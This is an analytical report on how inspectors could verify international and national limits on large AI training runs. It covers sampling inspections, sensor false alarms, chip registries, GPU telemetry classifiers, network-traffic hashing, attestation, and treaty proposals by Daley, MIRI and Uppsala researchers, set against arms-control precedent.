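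Some of the inputs depend on what the operator and the host will accept. The operator has to tolerate interruptions for snapshots and allow enough chips into the sample, and the host has to agree to the number of visits, m. Shavit expects operators to comply much more readily if monitoring adds 1% to the cost of training than if it adds 20%, and cites evidence from arms control that the strictest checks may make compliance less likely. *Inspection games in arms control* reports that, from 1985, specialists in these games turned to studying how the political and technical sides of verification are connected, partly because of the failures in Iraq and North Korea.

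The ratio of the penalty to the gain, b, is probably the hardest input to estimate. Under a monthly lottery, a violator gains nothing on average once the chance of a visit each month reaches 1/(1 + b). For a company that would lose five times what it hoped to gain, two visits a year are enough. A state that expects a lasting military lead, and fears only a penalty worth a tenth of it, would need about eleven visits a year.

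## Monitoring data centres between inspections

A government or company that accepts only four visits a year may still allow meters, cameras and a register of its chips. These can help inspectors decide where to make the four visits.

Suppose inspectors are responsible for 20 data centres over ten months, or 200 site-months, and an operator breaks the rules in one of those site-months. Inspectors who pick four site-months at random have a 2% chance of picking that one.

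Now suppose sensors flag 90% of violations and wrongly flag 2% of innocent site-months. Over the ten months they produce about four false alarms. If the violation also triggers an alarm, there are usually about five alarms, of which the inspectors can follow up four. Allowing for variation in the number of false alarms, they have about a 73% chance of finding the violation. They would need 146 random visits to have the same chance. But if the sensors flag 10% of innocent site-months, there are about 20 false alarms, and the chance falls to 18%.

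| Violations flagged | Innocent site-months flagged | Chance of finding the violation with four visits |
|---|---|---|
| No sensors | – | 2% |
| 90% | 2% | 73% |
| 90% | 10% | 18% |
| 99% | 10% | 20% |
| 60% | 0.5% | 60% |

When visits are this scarce, false alarms can do more harm than missed violations. Sensors that miss 40% of violations but rarely flag a compliant site perform three times as well as sensors that miss 10% of violations and flag 10% of compliant sites.

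Inspectors can resolve some alarms without a visit. For ambiguous findings, Baker and colleagues suggest a series of increasingly disruptive steps, from asking for clarification and investigating specific concerns to demanding that a cluster pause or imposing partial penalties. If inspectors could use written questions to rule out four fifths of the false alarms without ever dismissing a real violation, a 10% false-alarm rate would fall to 2%, and the chance of finding the violation would return to 73%.

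### Six layers of evidence

Baker and colleagues divide the possible evidence about AI chips into six "verification layers". One comes from security features inside the chips. Two come from devices outside the chips, namely network taps and analog sensors such as power meters. The other three depend on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images and public information as less robust supplements.

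A complete monitoring system has to establish whether the operator ran the work it declared, whether that work complies with the rules, whether the known data centres are also doing undeclared work, and whether the operator has chips elsewhere. A violator will probably exploit whichever of these the inspectors are worst at checking. If the system would expose a false declaration 95% of the time but a hidden data centre only 30% of the time, it gives roughly 30% protection, and installing more power meters in the known data centres would not raise that figure.

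Using several layers can also reduce false alarms. Suppose two independent sets of sensors each flag 90% of violations and 10% of innocent site-months. If inspectors visit only where both raise an alarm, they have grounds to visit in 81% of violations and 1% of innocent site-months. Four visits then find the violation about 78% of the time, compared with 18% for either set alone. The gain is smaller if both sets make the same mistakes, for example because some unusual but legal work produces power-meter and network-tap readings similar to those from training.

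### Finding and counting the chips

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates how feasible many of these methods are and how long they would take to prepare. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that believes building powerful AI under current conditions would most likely kill everyone. Its estimates date from November 2024.

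| Method | Feasibility | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Registry of chip owners and locations | High | Less than 1 year |
| Counting and identifying chips on site | High | Less than 1 year |
| Satellite images | High | Less than 1 year |
| Keeping track of key specialists | High | Less than 1 year |
| Joint monitoring of gates and perimeters | High | Less than 2 years |
| Remote location checks | High | 2–4 years |
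| Chips that show signs of tampering | High | 1–5 years |

Chip sampling also depends on a registry. A registry is easiest to keep for new chips, since millions of older ones are already in use and nobody has tracked them centrally. It reveals where the data centres are, which could help an enemy choose targets, though it doesn't record what the chips compute. Baker and colleagues point out that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted a similar risk when they told each other where their nuclear weapons bases were.

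Remote location checks could warn inspectors that a chip has moved. Servers in known places send the chip a signal and time its reply. Light travels about 200 kilometres through optical fibre in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within five milliseconds must be within about 500 kilometres of the server. This can show that a chip is no longer in the right part of the world, but not that somebody has taken it to another building in the same city, though hosts may like this lack of precision. Confirming which chip is replying is harder, because each chip has to prove its identity with a secret key that nobody else can copy. MIRI's *Summary* of the report, published in 2026, still says that chips need better protection against tampering before governments can rely on these checks.

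Cameras need much less development, and according to MIRI's *Summary*, inspectors could count chips and install cameras almost immediately with current technology. MIRI's report recommends cameras where routine visits would be too infrequent to reveal that someone had moved chips. It also suggests sending all equipment through a few gates that both sides watch, and cites the START nuclear treaty as a precedent. Most large data centres already have fences and cameras, so the main change would be to give inspectors access to those cameras or let them install their own. Cameras would keep an earlier chip count valid, as cameras and seals do in nuclear stores, but they would not show that a chip in its rack was running a forbidden job.

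Satellite images can help find hidden sites. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* explains that analysts can recognise a large data centre in images with a resolution of 50 centimetres, which show its main halls, electrical substation, rows of backup generators and cooling towers with large circular fans. Commercial images cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre. A series of images also shows how construction is progressing. The report found discrepancies between what companies had announced and what was visible at the two sites it studied, one in the United Arab Emirates and the other xAI's Colossus in Memphis.

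Satellite imaging does not require the host's agreement, and the images reveal little about its business. But Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in late 2024 that analysts can hardly determine the number, type or power consumption of chips from such images. The Federation accepts that nobody can see indoor hardware from space, but thinks that broad estimates of capacity are still useful. At a one-gigawatt site with 340,000 processors, an estimate 10% too low misses 34,000 of them.

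Small sites are a bigger weakness. The Federation's method is for data centres of at least 50 to 100 megawatts, since smaller ones may be inside ordinary buildings. A site just below 50 megawatts could hold about 17,000 of the newest chips, at about 210 kilowatts per rack of 72. In its report, MIRI therefore recommends tracking chips from the factory rather than searching for secret buildings, although it thinks a search might work if only sites with more than 50,000 chips matter.

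### Recognising training from a chip's own measurements

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they need evidence of what the chips are doing. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) tested whether the measurements that NVIDIA's chips already take are enough to distinguish training from other work.

They read nine counters once a second, including power draw, temperature, memory use, clock speeds and the traffic between the chip and the rest of the computer. This does not measurably slow the chip, whereas a more detailed method they cite adds 1,200% to 5,300% to the running time, which no operator would accept. The counters do not give access to the model's parameters, training data or code.

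Training uses about three times as much energy as answering questions for the same amount of text, because it requires more computation. To answer a question, a model calculates in one direction, from the input to the output. Training also requires working backwards to determine how to adjust each parameter, which takes about twice as much computation as the forward calculation.

Rahman and Tajdari made 1,404 runs on nine models of NVIDIA chip, from a laptop GPU to the B200, which is built for data centres. In 867 runs they trained or fine-tuned a model, and in 352 they ran a model that was already trained. The other 185 included scientific simulations, video rendering, cryptocurrency mining and idle chips. They used these labelled runs to build and test a random forest, a program that classifies by combining the votes of 400 decision trees. They tested it only on runs it had not learned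 from.

The classifier was right 98.2% of the time. It identified 98.9% of training and wrongly flagged 3.06% of other work. These results must include several hundred runs of disguised training, although the paper presents them as a baseline without deception, because they cover 1,396 runs and only 983 of the 1,404 were undisguised. On undisguised work alone, accuracy was 100% on new runs when the classifier was built with data from all nine chip models, and averaged 97.6% on kinds of work that were not in its data. When Rahman and Tajdari disguised training in ways that were new to the classifier, it identified between 43% in the hardest tests and nearly 100% where several chips worked together.

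The results for honest work are impressive, but their use to an inspectorate is limited. The experiment used about 117 GPU-hours, and no machine had more than eight GPUs, while a frontier run may occupy thousands of GPUs for months. All the chips came from NVIDIA, though some developers train on other makes. When the classifier was trained only on data from a consumer GPU, its accuracy on data centre chips was often below 50%. A classifier trained on data from eight of the nine GPU models was over 99% accurate on the ninth, so an inspectorate would need examples from many kinds of hardware.

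The false alarms are harder to deal with. If the 3.06% rate applies to each 30-second recording, a site with 10,000 chips that did no training would still produce about 880,000 false alarms a day, out of almost 29 million recordings. Inspectors would have to combine the recordings into a single judgement about the site. Longer recordings may not help much, because accuracy was 98.15% with five-second recordings and 98.21% with 30-second ones. The remaining errors probably come from similarities between kinds of work rather than from random noise.

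Rahman and Tajdari expect that a regulator looking for secret training would set the classifier to catch every run, even if that meant more false alarms. That makes sense if the regulator can check alarms easily, but it would be the wrong setting with only four visits for 200 site-months.

Training is also usually legal, and a developer may fine-tune small models every day. Like a power meter, the classifier cannot show how large a run is, so an inspectorate enforcing a limit on large runs still needs the job logs or network evidence.

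The counters are also useless if the operator can change the readings. Rahman and Tajdari say the method needs a protected way to read the counters, digital signatures on the data sent to the verifier, and proof that the monitoring software is the approved version. They describe this as moving the problem from machine learning to hardware security. *Can GPU Telemetry Verify LLM Training?* examines whether the pattern of power use over time can identify training. Its experiments trained and ran Llama and Qwen language models on a single GPU, so they don't show how the method performs on a large cluster either.

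### Power meters that the inspectors own

A separate power meter, which the operator's software does not control, may reveal more than intended. Rahman and Tajdari mention research from 2022 that used a magnetic sensor near a GPU's power cable to work out the structure of the neural network the GPU was running. An operator would therefore want to help decide how precise the meter is and who sees the raw data.

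According to MIRI's report, it is difficult to classify work from power use alone if the operator is a well-resourced state. The report suggests making the power meter more useful by carrying out one unusually deep inspection. An inspector reads the code, confirms that the chips are running an approved model and records how much power they use. Afterwards, inspectors only compare the meter's readings with that record and do not have to see the code again.

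This would allow one deep inspection to replace many shallow ones, but the recording is valid only for that model on those machines. If the developer releases a new model every two months, inspectors must return just as often, or the comparison gradually becomes meaningless.

### Recording network traffic

Unlike plutonium production, computation leaves no stockpile that an inspector can measure later (see section three). *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft from 2026, describes a way to create a lasting record of computation. The method is meant for rival states that do not trust each other's chips, and it should work with existing AI hardware.

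Network taps copy the traffic that enters and leaves a group of servers and calculate hashes of it. The verifier receives only the hashes, and the operator must either keep the traffic or be able to reproduce it. Later, the verifier picks some hashes at random and the operator has to produce the corresponding data. The operator fails the check if the data is missing or does not match the hash.

The data stays in the building, where it goes into a small cluster with no outside connection. The cluster contains at least three sets of computers: one that the operator trusts, one that the verifier trusts and one that a third party trusts. They rerun the declared work and check whether it produces the recorded traffic and complies with the rules. A result leaves the cluster only if all the sets agree, and it may be no more than a list of the hashes they checked.

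This system would let verifiers check any day for which the operator has to keep records, whereas inspectors on a monthly visit can find only what is there that month. Verifiers could also re-examine old records with better software, so a violator would have to worry about future methods of analysis as well as current ones.

The sampling formula gives the number of checks. The draft also considers using zero-knowledge proofs for these checks, which let an operator prove that a calculation was correct without showing the data. The proofs are slow to produce, taking about 800 seconds of GPU time for a single pass of a 13-billion-parameter model. Even so, 100 GPUs could produce about 11,000 proofs a day for a fleet of 200,000 GPUs. If none fails, that is enough to rule out a violation rate above 0.028% with 95% confidence.

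The imagined fleet answers 17 billion requests a day, so even 0.028% of them is almost five million. Whether that is negligible depends on what someone could do with five million answers from a forbidden model.

The draft is more convincing about monitoring finished models than about monitoring training. The data that chips exchange during training is expensive to record. One reader also objected that exact reruns are much harder for training, where each step depends on all the previous ones. In reply to another reader, the author suggested starting with inference and relying on audits of the finished model until methods for monitoring training are ready.

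Several components do not exist yet, including a secure device to remove hidden signals from outgoing traffic. The draft's target is a system that costs less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%, but nobody has built the complete system to test this.

MIRI's report favours the simpler approach of restricting the network. An operator would divide its chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast connections within each group and very slow ones to everything outside. The slow connections could carry text to users, but not the data that chips must exchange during a large training run. Inspectors could check the cables and watch them with cameras without seeing any code. According to the report, this needs only minor changes to existing technology. The main disadvantage is that it also rules out some permitted uses, such as generating video.

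### Evidence from inside the chip

Attestation, a signed statement by a chip about what it has run, could in principle replace much of this equipment. Baker and colleagues expect it to have the smallest margin of error of all the layers. Attestation depends on secure boot, which lets a chip start only with approved system software. A related feature, Confidential Computing, could allow a verifier's test to run on a developer's model without either side seeing the other's secrets. NVIDIA, Huawei and Google all have some version of this feature.

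These features are much less certain to be secure against a state. MIRI's report estimates that designing and testing a separate secure processor to sit beside the AI chip would take one to two years, and that making it in quantity and fitting it to existing chips would take another year. Both processors would sit in an enclosure that destroys the chip if someone tampers with it. Building the same protection into new AI chips might take three to five years.

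*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* recommends that researchers largely give up on chips that two rival states could both trust. It argues that nuclear arms control specialists have tried to build mutually trusted electronics for three decades and succeeded only with extremely simple devices. There is no accepted way to prove that a complex chip contains no hidden weakness.

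This objection is strong for a treaty between the United States and China, where one side would have to trust chips that the other may have influenced. It is weaker for a national regulator, which may be willing to trust the manufacturer. The regulator would also be auditing a company, which usually has fewer resources than a state and more to lose from breaking the law. Attestation could therefore be useful in domestic audits years before it is acceptable in a treaty.

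### What the staff know

A large training run involves many people, some of whom know things that meters can't measure, such as the run's purpose. Whistleblower programmes and interviews require no new technology. Baker and colleagues consider them the most readily available layers, but say their effectiveness is unclear because it depends on how many people are involved and how loyal they are.

If 100 employees know about a violation and each has a 3% chance of reporting it within a year, there is a 95% chance that at least one will. With only ten employees, the chance is 26%. These figures assume that people decide independently, but staff who share a strong belief in the project, or fear the same government, may all stay silent. The chance also falls as AI systems take over research and fewer people need to know what a run is for.

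Interviews can reveal inconsistencies between employees' accounts, or between an account and the logs. They can also expose trade secrets that have nothing to do with the rules, so an agreement would have to limit the questions. Baker and colleagues recommend that staff report a narrow set of violations to a designated body rather than to the public. They also warn that better lie detectors could make interviews more effective but would be easy to abuse.

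The sixth layer, national intelligence, needs no permission from the host, which makes it difficult to use as shared evidence. An agency that intercepts a message about a secret data centre may not want to reveal how it did so, and a third country cannot easily check the claim. States may also fear that agreed monitoring will become another form of espionage.

### What inspectors do once there are sensors

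If sensors provide most of the evidence, inspectors need to visit to check that the sensors still work, as well as to investigate alarms. A broken or disabled meter may raise no alarm, so inspectors who visit only in response to alarms may never discover it.

Baker and colleagues argue that, even with secure boot, inspectors have to examine some chips at random for signs of tampering unless the chips are practically impossible to tamper with. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes that auditors of the largest data centres receive continuous, detailed, anonymised usage reports. Regulators might later inspect the sites to confirm that nobody has tampered with the chips, and their findings should match the reports.

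*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes a system in which sensors and guards continuously watch who enters the building, which equipment they touch, the cables of the network taps and the outer perimeter. Inspectors occasionally check a random sample of the seals and sensors, and of the simple optical parts that control where data can go. One of these parts is a splitter made of two fused strands of glass, which inspectors can examine under a microscope. They can also replace a part on the spot and take it to a laboratory for more thorough tests. They do not try to establish that a foreign-made processor can be trusted, because no inspection could show that.

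Such a visit can be less intrusive than a search for violations, because the inspector needs to see cables, seals and serial numbers but not code or model parameters.

The sampling formula gives the number of racks to examine. Suppose a site has 1,400 racks with 72 processors each, about 100,000 in total, and a forbidden run would need 4% of them. To hide the run, the operator would have to interfere with the sensors on 56 racks. An inspector who examines 57 racks at random has about a 90% chance of picking at least one of those 56. The inspector must then recognise the interference, for instance by running a known job on the rack and comparing the sensor's reading with the expected one.

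However, these checks use up visits. If the inspectors in the first example keep one of their four visits for a site that has raised no alarm, their chance of finding the violation falls from 73% to about 60%. They could avoid some of this loss by also checking the sensors whenever they investigate an alarm, but those visits would not reach the sites whose sensors raise the fewest alarms. An agreement could instead count maintenance visits separately, as the 1963 American plan for unmanned seismic stations did.

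### When access has to replace sensors

All this assumes that the sensors are good enough to rely on. MIRI's report says that most of the methods it describes are not ready and need years of research. It concludes that governments can often make up for the missing technology with more physical access, whereas others hope that technology will make inspections less necessary.

In the example with 200 site-months, inspectors without sensors need 146 visits to match what four visits achieve with good sensors. It would be simpler to station someone permanently at each of the 20 sites. These resident inspectors would also have to read logs and code to find out what the chips are computing, because in 2026 the methods closest to ready mostly show where the chips are. Logs and code are among the things that operators most want to protect.

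Monitoring therefore cannot yet substitute for inspections when a host refuses both deep access and many visits. The case for substituting it is stronger in a national system, where the regulator can require a company to provide its records and punish it for false ones. The kind of telemetry Rahman and Tajdari tested might already help such a regulator decide which records to request.

The parties to a treaty could begin with frequent, thorough inspections and scale them back as the sensors pass agreed tests. They would have to define the tests in advance, including the highest acceptable false-alarm rate. Otherwise the host will want to scale back inspections as soon as the sensors are installed, and the inspectors may never agree that the sensors work well enough.

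## Proposed agreements between states on large training runs

The United States and China have no treaty that lets either check the other's training runs, but researchers have proposed terms for one. Three designs published between November 2025 and August 2026 differ on whether inspectors or sensors should come first.

Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, would begin verification with records. In his test case, the two countries declare every training run above a compute threshold before it begins. A run can be any size, provided that it is declared and monitored. National law requires laboratories, cloud companies and operators of large clusters to keep records that nobody can alter unnoticed. A joint secretariat compares these records with chip inventories and other monitoring, and asks for access if something suggests a violation.

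*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), written for MIRI, proposes a treaty to stop development altogether. The draft bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP and further training of existing models above 10^23 FLOP. Any run above 10^22 FLOP needs the inspectors' approval. If the monitors cannot establish well enough what a group of chips is doing, the operator must switch the chips off.

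The third proposal came out of a research event at Uppsala's Alva Myrdal Centre. In *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari propose a new organisation for many countries that would rely mainly on continuous monitoring.

| | Daley | Scher and colleagues | Andersson Sundén and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main evidence | Operators' records | Inspectors with continuing access to the chips | Power-grid, chip export and cloud data, voluntary telemetry |
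| What brings inspectors | Records that do not match | Every run above 10^22 FLOP, and suspicion of hidden chips | An anomaly, a member's request, or a routine visit to a top-tier site |
| What they may see | Narrowly specified records, then negotiated access | All training code and data, and checkpoints on request | Left open |

### How often inspectors would come

In Daley's design, the number of visits depends on how often the records fail to match, so he doesn't specify one. If the two countries have 100 declared sites that report every month, and 1% of honest reports contain a discrepancy that only a visit can explain, there would be 12 unnecessary visits a year. But monthly reports are too slow, since a one-gigawatt site could finish a very large run in less than four days. Daley writes that a system which finds a run only after someone has copied the model provides "information, not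 a warning", and he asks for checks during training. If the sites report daily, the same 1% produces 365 unnecessary visits a year. The number would fall back to 12 only if no more than about one honest report in 3,000 contained such a discrepancy.

The parties would therefore probably haggle over what counts as a discrepancy, much as Washington and Moscow haggled over a quota. They would probably also haggle over the automatic triggers that Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose. Under that proposal, unusual computing activity would set off an inspection without any government having to make an accusation, because states have tended not to demand challenge inspections when the suspect had a powerful patron. This would remove one political obstacle, but someone would still have to decide how sensitive the trigger is, and a government that wants few inspections will argue for an insensitive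 one. The proposal leaves that decision for later.

Its case for putting monitoring first comes from a database of 99 verification mechanisms in arms control agreements from 1959 to 2015. Institutional inspectors, who work for an international body, use remote monitoring at eight to nine times the rate of inspectors whom rival states send to each other. *Who Watches?*, by Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, gives some of the counts behind such comparisons. The parties inspect each other in 58 of the 61 mechanisms in agreements between two states. Institutional bodies account for only 21% of all mechanisms but carry out 9 of the 13 challenge verifications.

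The ratio for remote monitoring is based on about 21 institutional mechanisms and 78 others. If, for example, seven of the 21 and three of the 78 used it, the ratio would be 8.7, and one more case among the 78 would lower it to 6.5. The comparison also understates how much rivals watch each other from a distance. Rivals use their own satellites, which the database records separately, and all ten clauses that forbid interference with such observation are in two-party treaties. The data show that international bodies tend to install cameras and sensors, but not that sensors made it possible to inspect less.

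The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues relies on inspectors being on site continuously, at least initially. Within 120 days, each country must move every group of chips with more computing capacity than 16 H100s into declared facilities and submit a register, which it must update at least every 90 days. It must also give 14 days' notice before moving chips. The draft suggests that inspection teams should be able to reach any site within 12 hours of landing at an international airport.

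Scher and colleagues call their numbers guesses, but a calculation supports the limit of 16 chips. At full speed, 16 H100s need about a week for 10^22 FLOP, so they would need about two years for a forbidden run of 10^24 FLOP. Finishing such a run sooner would require a larger cluster, which the treaty would place under monitoring.

Random sampling could in theory replace the permanent presence of inspectors. By Shavit's equation, inspectors would need to make about 765,000 chip checks a year to have a 90% chance of finding a run that exceeds the limit by 10^24 FLOP among ten million H100s. He guesses that one inspector could make 1,000 checks a year, so this would take about 765 inspectors. Sampling also requires chips that record what they compute, which most chips do not do. Scher and colleagues expect that fewer inspections will be needed once engineers have developed tamper-resistant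 mechanisms on the chips.

### How much they would see

Under the MIRI draft, inspectors see nearly everything about a training run that needs approval. The operator hands over all the training code and data and an estimate of the computation. American and Chinese inspectors must both approve the run in writing, on site. They also check that the code uses only techniques from an approved list, so they have to understand the training method. They cannot take data or storage devices out of the building, but the treaty's technical body shares information about declared runs with both governments.

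This is a lot to show a rival, though it may be more tolerable because the permitted runs are small. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the frontier in 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, three times the limit. But the same buildings would still hold the older, larger models that companies may continue to use, and those models' parameters would be worth stealing.

Daley's secretariat would see much less. It receives only specified records and, if they raise suspicion, asks for "managed access", an arms control term for a visit under conditions that let the host shield unrelated secrets. If the host shields too much, the inspecting government remains in doubt. Under the MIRI draft, the host loses the use of its chips until somebody resolves the doubt, which gives an operator a reason to offer access. It would also make the technical body very powerful, since a finding of insufficient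 assurance could shut down a data centre that had done nothing wrong.

The Uppsala data suggest that the depth of an inspection depends on who conducts it. According to Chennery and colleagues, institutional inspectors tend to have access to wider areas, while rivals who inspect each other concentrate on particular items. The inspection at a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk was constant but not especially deep, with 30 American inspectors living beside the factory for 13 years to watch every truck that left the gate.

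Pay may also limit how deeply inspectors can audit. Andersson Sundén and colleagues report that nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers in frontier AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million. An inspectorate gains little from the right to see training code if it cannot hire people able to read it. Wan and colleagues expect governments to accept reporting duties and triggered checks for frontier models more readily than deep access to systems and data.

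### Why a state with nothing to hide may refuse

Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that fear of secret cheating cannot by itself explain why states so seldom limit their weapons, because a state that wanted to prove its compliance could let inspectors in. But inspectors who confirm that a base contains no forbidden weapons also learn how to attack it. Any deal has to provide enough transparency to deter cheating without giving the other side too large a military advantage, and sometimes no level of access does both.

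Their model has one state that might arm and another that monitors it. If the monitoring state has to rely on its own spies and satellites, a deal is possible when

[λ + τ × (1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret attempt to arm succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the other side detects an attempt. S is what the two states together save by avoiding an arms race or war, G is what the cheat gains from being armed, and k is the cost of trying. The original also discounts future payoffs slightly. The left side is the most a cheat can expect to lose, and the right side is the temptation to cheat.

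Suppose λ is 10%, G is 60 and k is 1, so that the temptation is 5. If S is 20, a 17% chance of detection per period is enough to deter cheating. If S is 10, the chance has to be 44%. If S is below 5, even certain detection does not deter cheating. The less the parties stand to gain from the agreement, the more likely inspectors must be to detect cheating.

If spies and satellites are not enough, the state has to allow more access, which raises τ but also exposes other things. Coe and Vaynman find this trade-off in three periods. After the Gulf War, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections even though it was not hiding weapons, because it believed the United States would use the information to overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, France insisted on inspections, while Britain resisted them because they would have shown how weak its forces were. The most successful agreement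 of that time covered large warships, which spies could count without inspections. During the Cold War, most agreements covered weapons that each side could observe on its own.

Data centres look like a hard case for inspection. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) studies technologies with both civilian and military uses. As Daley summarises its comparison, missile silos are easy to recognise and observe from outside, while a fermenter may make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, in a plant full of unrelated commercial secrets. A cluster resembles a silo in its size and power supply but, like a fermenter, it can be put to different uses, and the same chips may serve commercial customers, intelligence analysts and the military. An inspector who checks whether a run stayed below the threshold could also learn how quickly the country can mobilise computing power.

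The model assumes that monitoring can miss cheating but never raises a false alarm. This fits AI badly, because the classifiers that might monitor chips do raise false alarms. Each one may lead to a visit that exposes secrets without uncovering a violation, which makes the trade-off worse.

### Daley's loop

Daley's main claim is that the problems of verification make one another worse. Better software finds more violations in the same data, but it also reveals more about everything else in the data. The inspected state therefore releases less, which leaves the other side with more doubt. Domestic opponents use that doubt to demand a higher standard of proof, which requires more access and so increases the fear of spying again.

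The claim about software is plausible. Daley suggests that a series of chip attestations could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, and that outage records could show how reliable a country's computing is. Combined with satellite images and hiring data, they might reveal when a laboratory is preparing its next model. However, software can get better at recognising forbidden training without getting better at guessing military plans. Much depends on whether the inspecting side can keep the raw data and analyse it again.

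Despite this fear, governments still supply data to the IAEA. According to an agency report quoted by Baker, there has been no substantiated case of a leak since 1970, nor a complaint of one from any state under safeguards. Iraq, by contrast, expected its information to reach a government that wanted to overthrow it. Who receives the data may matter as much as what they contain, so the IAEA's record gives little reassurance about the MIRI draft, which deliberately gives rival governments information about each other's runs.

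The weakest part of the argument is the claim that doubt leads states to demand more inspections. In the test ban talks, the United States lowered its demand for inspections even though the Soviet Union admitted no inspectors, largely because seismologists had learned more from outside the country. AI offers fewer such opportunities because a training run gives off no signal that instruments on another continent can detect. Still, chip sales, satellite images and electricity data could reduce doubt without the host's consent.

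Daley also disagrees with Coe and Vaynman about domestic opponents. Daley thinks they drive the loop, because their consent is necessary and they can exploit any remaining doubt. Coe and Vaynman think domestic politics is difficult only because the trade-off is usually so severe that no acceptable monitoring would satisfy the hawks. If they are right, monitoring that exposed less would also weaken the opposition. According to New Books Network's summary of *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), Jane Vaynman has since argued that uncertainty caused by a change of leader or social unrest can even make arms control possible.

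The loop is therefore possible but not inevitable. The United States and the Soviet Union did each agree to let the other's inspectors live beside its factories.

### When better sensors help

The first step of the loop depends on how many records the inspecting state needs and how many the host is willing to release. Suppose the inspecting state wants a 90% chance of finding a violation, and each record has a 1% chance of revealing one. By the sampling formula, it needs 230 records. Suppose each record also has a 0.1% chance of revealing a military secret, and the host accepts at most a 25% risk of losing one. The host can release up to 287 records, so an agreement is possible.

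| Chance that a record reveals the violation | Chance that it reveals a secret | Fewest records the inspectors need | Most records the host will release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1% | 230 | 287 |
| 2% | 0.2% | 114 | 143 |
| 2% | 0.3% | 114 | 95 |
| 2% | 0.1% | 114 | 287 |

If better software doubles both the chance of finding secrets and the chance of finding violations, the host releases half as many records, but the inspectors also need only half as many. An agreement becomes impossible only if the software improves much more at finding secrets than at finding violations, as in the third row. If it improves only at finding violations, a much wider range of agreements is possible.

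This is less favourable over time because the host has to consider what a rival may learn from stored records with the software of five years from now. If the host expects the risk per record to triple, it will release no more than 95 records today, but the inspectors still need 230. Future software would also find old violations, but by then the model would already exist. Details of a cluster do lose some of their military value when the owner replaces the chips. Requiring inspectors to delete records after a year would help the host more than it hurt the inspectors, if the host could confirm the deletion.

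*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, 2025) argues, optimistically, that investing in verification now lowers both its cost and the security concerns, which makes more agreements possible. The table supports this view if the new tools reveal less per record. If the tools are only cheaper, security concerns could rise or fall.

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, calculates how the cost of monitoring affects how long two countries can sustain a pause in AI development, counting only monetary costs. In his model, both countries' stocks of chips keep growing during the pause. The longer it lasts, the faster a country that cheats can catch up with the frozen frontier, and the less time the other has to respond. In his example, a follower that starts six months behind needs 12 months to catch up at the beginning of the pause but only 5.7 months two years later. Deterring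 it therefore takes more and more monitoring, which after 18.9 months costs more than the pause is worth to at least one side. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this limit to 31.8 months, while doubling it means the pause is never worthwhile.

The numbers come from an invented scenario, and Gan leaves out the harm to security that Coe and Vaynman consider decisive. But under his mechanism, no fixed interval between checks stays adequate. The MIRI draft's 90-day register would at first be out of date by at most a quarter of the time available for a response, and two years later by at most just over half. The draft's resident inspectors would reduce the problem, but a treaty that relied on visits would need more frequent ones as chips accumulated.

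The number of places to check could also grow. According to Scher and colleagues, better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given capability to about a third each year. After two years, a limit of 16 H100s would have to fall below two to provide the same protection. To slow such improvements, their proposed treaty would also ban certain AI research.

### Separating the signal from the secret

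Daley's first remedy is "filterability", which means that the monitoring system itself should separate evidence of compliance from everything else. The inspected state should be able to verify what the system collected, kept and passed on, so that it does not have to trust inspectors to ignore what they are not supposed to see.

Arms control offers small-scale examples of verification. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a radiation detector used under the INF Treaty that distinguished missile types by their neutron emissions with little disruption to the host. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) proposes a warhead test that reveals no other information about the isotopes. The test uses only analog components, which are easier for both sides to authenticate. The test objects were simpler than real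 warheads, however, and no state has yet tried to verify the dismantling of nuclear weapons under an arms control agreement with another.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) uses hashed records of network traffic, which the host opens only on request. This can limit what inspectors see while preserving the evidence, but someone still has to check the declared work against the records.

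Daley also cites recent research that measured and reduced leakage in six limited verification tasks. He thinks it demonstrates a method but does not show that a whole monitoring system could withstand a hostile state. In *AI Verification*, Harack (2026) is more hopeful that new tools can make agreements credible without requiring states or firms to reveal their secrets.

A cryptographic method called a zero-knowledge proof can limit what the exchange with an inspector reveals, but the answer itself also carries information. If an inspector can repeatedly ask whether a run exceeded a given size, changing the size each time, ten yes-or-no answers can distinguish about a thousand possible sizes. An agreement would therefore have to fix the questions or limit their number, even if each answer seems harmless. Daley wants tests for this kind of repeated questioning, and for what a rival could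 learn by combining the answers with other data. No protocol can prevent an intelligence agency from drawing conclusions from satellite images and job advertisements.

### Testing before the treaty

The second remedy is to test monitoring methods jointly before governments commit to positions. Daley's precedent is the Group of Scientific Experts, an international group that spent two decades developing and testing ideas for detecting nuclear explosions. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty later incorporated many of them. The treaty's negotiators did not have to begin by arguing about what a seismic network could detect, as the delegations of 1958 did.

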